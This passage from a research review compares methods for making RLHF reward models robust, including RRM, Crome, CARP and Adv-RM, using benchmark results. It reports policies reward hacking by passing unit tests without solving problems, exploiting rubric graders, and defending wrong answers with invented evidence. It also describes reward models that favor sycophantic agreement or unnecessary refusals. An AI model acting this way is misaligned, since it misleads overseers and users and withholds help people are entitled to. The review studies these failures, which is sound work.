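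Every candidate in the test was on topic, so the result, like RRM's shorter best-of-N choices, suggests that the correction extends beyond pairs with an off-topic response.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tested how much such a phrase can lower a reward model's accuracy. They added it to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses, then to a random 30% of the test responses. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points on test pairs from the same source as its training data. The accuracy of their own model, which separates features relevant to the reward from the rest inside the network, fell by 1.7 points.

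Artifacts that nobody planted are harder to remove than the phrase Liu and colleagues added. They inserted it at random, so it was unrelated to answer quality, whereas length and formatting are often related to it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tied a keyword to better answers in *Alignment Tampering*, and RRM slowed the keyword's spread during reinforcement learning but did not stop it. A fixed phrase is also easier to isolate than a diffuse quality such as a confident tone.

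### Results from other teams

Two teams have retrained RRM and compared it with their own methods on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, rewrites answers to change one quality. Lu and colleagues' method, CARP, scores how well a response reflects its prompt and adds that score to the reward model's training loss. The table gives average accuracy over the benchmark's four categories.

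| Test | Base model and design | Ordinary (%) | RRM (%) | Rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues (Crome) | Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 | 82.04 | 83.15 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 |
| | Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 | 66.23 | 70.69 |
| | Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 |
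| Lu and colleagues (CARP) | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 83.09 | 84.38 | 85.42 |
| | Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 75.50 | 75.51 | 76.63 |

RRM beat the ordinary reward model in all eight settings, though once by only 0.01 points, and CARP beat RRM in all eight. Both teams had an interest in how RRM compared with CARP. But when Lu and colleagues weighted the categories by their number of pairs, RRM beat CARP on the smaller model, 75.51% to 74.54%.

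The most reliable finding is the improvement on Chat Hard, which recurred in all eight settings with gains of 2 to 13 points. The loss on Reasoning mostly did not recur, since accuracy rose in seven of the eight. Safety accuracy rose in four settings and fell in four, including drops of 8.8 and 14.3 points in Lu and colleagues' tests. One possible cause of the drops is that the augmented data labels an unsafe answer as the winner whenever the alternative is off topic. Lu and colleagues also had to change how the method handles ties, which may have contributed.

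Crome's lead over RRM comes mainly from Safety, where it scored 6 to 12 points higher in every setting. On Chat Hard, RRM scored higher in three of the six comparisons. Crome also relies on an outside model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write its extra training answers, while RRM only reuses existing ones. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker open model, Crome's average lead on the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6.

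The same experiment also used reWordBench, which changes the wording or layout of RewardBench examples without changing which response is better. The ordinary model picked the better response 59.97% of the time, RRM 64.68% and Crome 67.90%. RRM was not trained on these changes, so its lead of nearly five points over the ordinary model is some evidence that it also resists artifacts that were not deliberately inserted.

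Their best-of-N results are less encouraging for RRM. A GPT-4 judge compared the responses that each reward model chose from 32 candidates. Crome's choice beat RRM's in 45.46% of cases and lost in 22.01%, while it beat the ordinary reward model's in 44.79% and lost in 21.88%. RRM therefore did no better against Crome than the model it was meant to improve on, and the results with 4, 8 and 16 candidates show the same pattern. These are raw win rates, not adjusted for length, so a judge that favors longer responses may have undervalued shorter ones. In Liu's tests, RRM made only modest gains in raw win rate.

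Liu and colleagues didn't use RRM for reinforcement learning, the setting in which a policy has the most opportunity to exploit a reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did so in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, where they compared it with their own method, Adv-RM. Adv-RM trains a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly, adds about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected examples, and repeats the process once. Training with Adv-RM kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as training with an ordinary reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues call RRM "quite a strong baseline" but found its training much less stable than Adv-RM's. They show this as curves and give no figures for RRM.

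Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether responses swapped in from other prompts, as in RRM's augmentation, could fool an ordinary reward model. None did across 128 prompts, while Adv-RM's responses almost always did. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that most of their augmented pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much. Finding harder examples takes more compute. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, including policy training, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues note that developers could use RRM and Adv-RM together.

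## What does the view leave unsolved?

Liu and colleagues want a reward model to learn how well a response answers its prompt and to ignore whatever can be judged from the response alone. A model trained this way could ignore qualities that people want regardless of the prompt, and could still learn biases that depend on the prompt.

### Safety under any prompt

Some responses, such as instructions for building a weapon, are unsafe whatever the question was. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues concede that their labeling rules can mark an unsafe response as the winner, or as tied with a safe one.

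Suppose people reject a response because it is unsafe. Their choice appears once in the training data, and the same two responses appear twice more as a tie under other prompts. For a reward model that judged safety from the responses alone, the average target would be $(1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3$, or a 67% chance for the safe response instead of 100%. Filtering probably makes this worse because it keeps the ties in which the first reward model strongly preferred one response. If that model had learned to prefer safe responses under any prompt, filtering would keep these ties. A large network could still learn to prefer the safe response whenever both are on topic, which is the usual case when it scores a policy.

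The test results don't settle how much harm this does. RRM's Safety score on RewardBench rose at the larger model size, and other teams' retrained versions gained in some settings and lost in others. With the 2-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues report "some regression" on Safety and Reasoning and suggest that both categories are partly context-free. But their figures show a fall only in Reasoning, while Safety went from 72.70% to 72.71%. Few of the new pairs could have had the problem, because PKU-SafeRLHF, the only source devoted to safety, supplied about 27,000 of the roughly 800,000 pairs in the source datasets.

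For future work, Liu and colleagues propose using a separate safety model to remove new pairs whose winner looks unsafe, or having an AI check the new pairs against written rules on safety, style and factuality. Either filter could work, but it would need a list of the prompt-independent qualities to protect, and part of RRM's appeal is that it doesn't need a list of artifacts. Both filters also depend on the judgment of another model, which may have its own biases.

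### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The answer "You're right, it's Sydney" agrees with the user only if the user suggested Sydney. In Liu's causal graph, agreement therefore counts as contextual signal, and pairing responses with other prompts may not stop a reward model from rewarding it.

The new pairs could even make agreement a better predictor of the label. Suppose that one of two answers agrees with the user, and that people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. That answer also appears in four mixed pairs and wins all of them because it is on topic. The off-topic responses can't agree with a user whose question they don't address. Before filtering, picking the agreeing answer is then right in

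$$\frac{0.6 + 4 \times 1}{5} = 92\%$$

of these pairs, whereas the same augmentation turns length into little better than a coin flip. The reward model can credit the four wins to topic instead, and the filter drops most of these pairs as too easy. The likeliest outcome is that the method leaves the bias about where it was. Flattering stock phrases such as "Great question!" are different, because they read the same under any prompt and the ties do count against them.

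Yang and colleagues present their planted-phrase experiment as a test of "sycophantic bias", but the planted phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", doesn't depend on what the user believes. A reward model could give the phrase no weight and still reward agreement with a false claim.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether reward models favor responses that agree with the user. They examined five open reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They took questions from four sets and kept only those that a reward model got right on its own. Then they added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model preferred the response that agreed with the suggestion.

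| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The best one still switched to the user's wrong answer almost a quarter of the time. Fein and colleagues also tried to find and remove a single direction in the network's internal activations that represented agreement. They could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses. RRM was not among the five models, so its rate of agreement is unknown.

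### When people want a longer answer

A request for a detailed explanation needs a longer answer than a request for a date. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) studied how removing length bias affects requests that need long answers. They tested two corrections: balancing the training pairs by length, and the two output heads of ODIN. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, both corrections weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy. Both also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer response.

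The damage from length balancing carried over to the policy. Its responses averaged 125 tokens after reinforcement learning, down from 198 before. A GPT-4o judge preferred them to an uncorrected policy's responses in 25% of comparisons and preferred the uncorrected policy's in 45%. Bu and colleagues' own method keeps ODIN's length head but learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. It won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 28%, and its responses averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected policy. These results come from single runs without error estimates.

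RRM should in theory avoid this trade-off. Whether a length is suitable depends on the prompt, so it is part of the contextual signal, and Liu's method removes only a general preference for long or short responses. But the new pairs don't show which prompts call for detail, because the on-topic response wins whatever its length. The reward model has to learn that from the original pairs, which also contain the general preference for length. Liu and colleagues report average lengths without separating the prompts that need long answers from the rest, so their results can't show whether RRM learned the difference.

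Developers can overcorrect for length bias. Fein and colleagues gave reward models school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer and a correct one. The correct answer was either normal length (about 171 words) or padded (about 477 words), and they measured length bias by how much padding changed the rate at which a model picked it. The older DeBERTa model favored padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for long responses, penalized padding and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one.

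The direction of length bias also depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues found that the comparison models they trained on mathematics gave longer solutions lower scores. RRM has an advantage here over a fixed penalty per token, which would worsen a bias towards short answers, because RRM's pairs discourage any general preference for longer or shorter answers.

### Pressure that moves to another bias

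Removing one bias doesn't stop a policy from exploiting others. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares its two lead authors with *One Bias After Another*, reports an experiment on this. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, using reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. They applied a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each setting.

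| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is right. The larger penalty made the policy slightly more confident and much less accurate on open questions, while multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Its confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty produced none of these changes, so the penalty caused them.

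The proposed explanation is that hedging adds words and reward models score it lower. The second part is supported by Fein and colleagues, who found that putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers lowered five reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. But the explanation accounts for the small rise in confidence better than the large fall in accuracy, and the penalty experiment didn't check whether the reward model was pushing the policy towards confidence. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the larger penalty is 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

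#### Why fixed test data can't certify success

How a policy behaves after training depends partly on which responses it could produce before training, and a fixed test set such as RewardBench contains no information about that.

A simplified case shows why this matters. Let the reward be $w_\ell \ell + w_c c$, where $\ell$ is a response's length and $c$ its confidence, and suppose both are normally distributed across the starting policy's responses. The exact solution to the RLHF objective then raises average confidence by

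$$\frac{w_c v + w_\ell k}{\beta}$$

where $v$ is the variance of confidence and $k$ is its covariance with length, both measured on the starting policy. Removing the length bias sets $w_\ell$ to zero. Take $w_c$, $w_\ell$, $v$ and $\beta$ all equal to 1. If longer responses tend to hedge, with $k = -0.5$, the correction increases the rise in confidence from 0.5 to 1. If longer responses tend to be more confident, with $k = 0.5$, it reduces the rise from 1.5 to 1. The reward model and the correction are the same in both cases, so any fixed test gives the same score.

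The proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* extends this idea to four starting policies. The correction works cleanly for one. For another, it improves the responses but also shifts a second bias. For a third, it shifts a second bias without improving anything, and for the last it makes the responses worse. Any score on the fixed data is the same for all four, even if the test includes the true quality of each response. To tell them apart, one must examine the policies before and after the correction and measure other biases as well as quality.

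The gap also appears in practice. One published correction estimates how reward varies with length across a whole set of responses and subtracts the trend. In the team's tests on five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a length direction from the network's activations, lowered this same-prompt average to about 0.04.

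#### Where RRM stands

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 methods, including RRM, and finds that none has enough reported evidence to certify success. The results for RRM and eleven others showed a gain but did not rule out a shift to other biases. Five methods showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, and the evidence for the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

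RRM's strengths are that it targets many artifacts at once, which leaves a policy fewer to exploit than a length penalty does, and that Liu and colleagues tested the policies it produced. But apart from artifacts they had planted themselves, they tracked only length in those policies. They used a single starting policy and did not measure confidence, agreement or refusals. Among the twelve methods, Srivastava and colleagues' Crome is the only one for which a specific behavior other than length was measured, namely how often the policy refused harmless requests.

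If pressure does move to other biases after RRM training, it could plausibly move to prompt-dependent ones, since the augmentation leaves them in place. Agreement, for example, is already linked to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other users. Responses that endorsed the writer's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. A reward model that stops favoring length might therefore make endorsement more likely. In the length-penalty experiment, however, the policy did not become significantly more likely to abandon its answers when a user pushed back.

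Changing the training data to reduce one bias can also increase another. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted preference pairs to reduce reliance on style, accuracy fell by 44 points on one group of test pairs, in which the better response helps with a harmless request. They traced the drop to their method giving less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal. The reward model had become more favorable to unnecessary refusals.

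### Causes other than spurious features

Liu's diagnosis concerns what a reward model learns from its data, but other accounts identify different causes. Hong and colleagues, in a 2025 ICML paper, trace over-optimization to variation in hidden-state norms. A hidden state is the vector of numbers the network uses to represent a response, and its norm is the vector's length. The usual reward model multiplies this vector by a set of weights to get the score, so a vector with a large norm can produce an extreme score even if it points in an ordinary direction and no artifact is involved. The two accounts are compatible, since artifacts could determine which responses get extreme scores, but rebalancing the data would not by itself control the norms.

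RRM doesn't address noisy and inconsistent human labels, because it treats each original label as correct and adds new ones by rule. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, blame reward hacking on such labels as well as on shortcuts. Their reward model represents its uncertainty instead of giving every response a single score.

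The problem is harder when a bias comes from the raters' own tastes. If people prefer longer answers, a reward model that favors length has predicted their preferences correctly. The evidence suggests that raters' tastes are partly responsible. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which choosing the longer response matched about 57% of human choices in two large collections. It also cites findings that raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and favor responses that match the user's beliefs. Singhal and colleagues' results show that reward models can exaggerate such tastes, so training also contributes. RRM can counter a general taste for length whether it comes from the raters or from training. But deciding whether it should requires a judgment about what people would want on reflection, which preference data can't supply.

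Some reward hacking misleads the human raters themselves. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Human approval rose while accuracy barely changed. A reward model that perfectly predicted those raters' judgments would have rewarded the same behavior.

Reward hacking can also occur without a learned preference. A coding policy can pass a unit test by returning the expected output for the tested inputs without solving the problem. Policies can also exploit graders that follow written criteria. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which a weak language model checked responses against a rubric during reinforcement learning. A panel of stronger judges rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak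 model newly marked as met, from 39% to 65% over training. Checking answers directly, as Liu and colleagues suggest for mathematics and code, would avoid a preference model's artifacts, but the policy could still exploit the checker.
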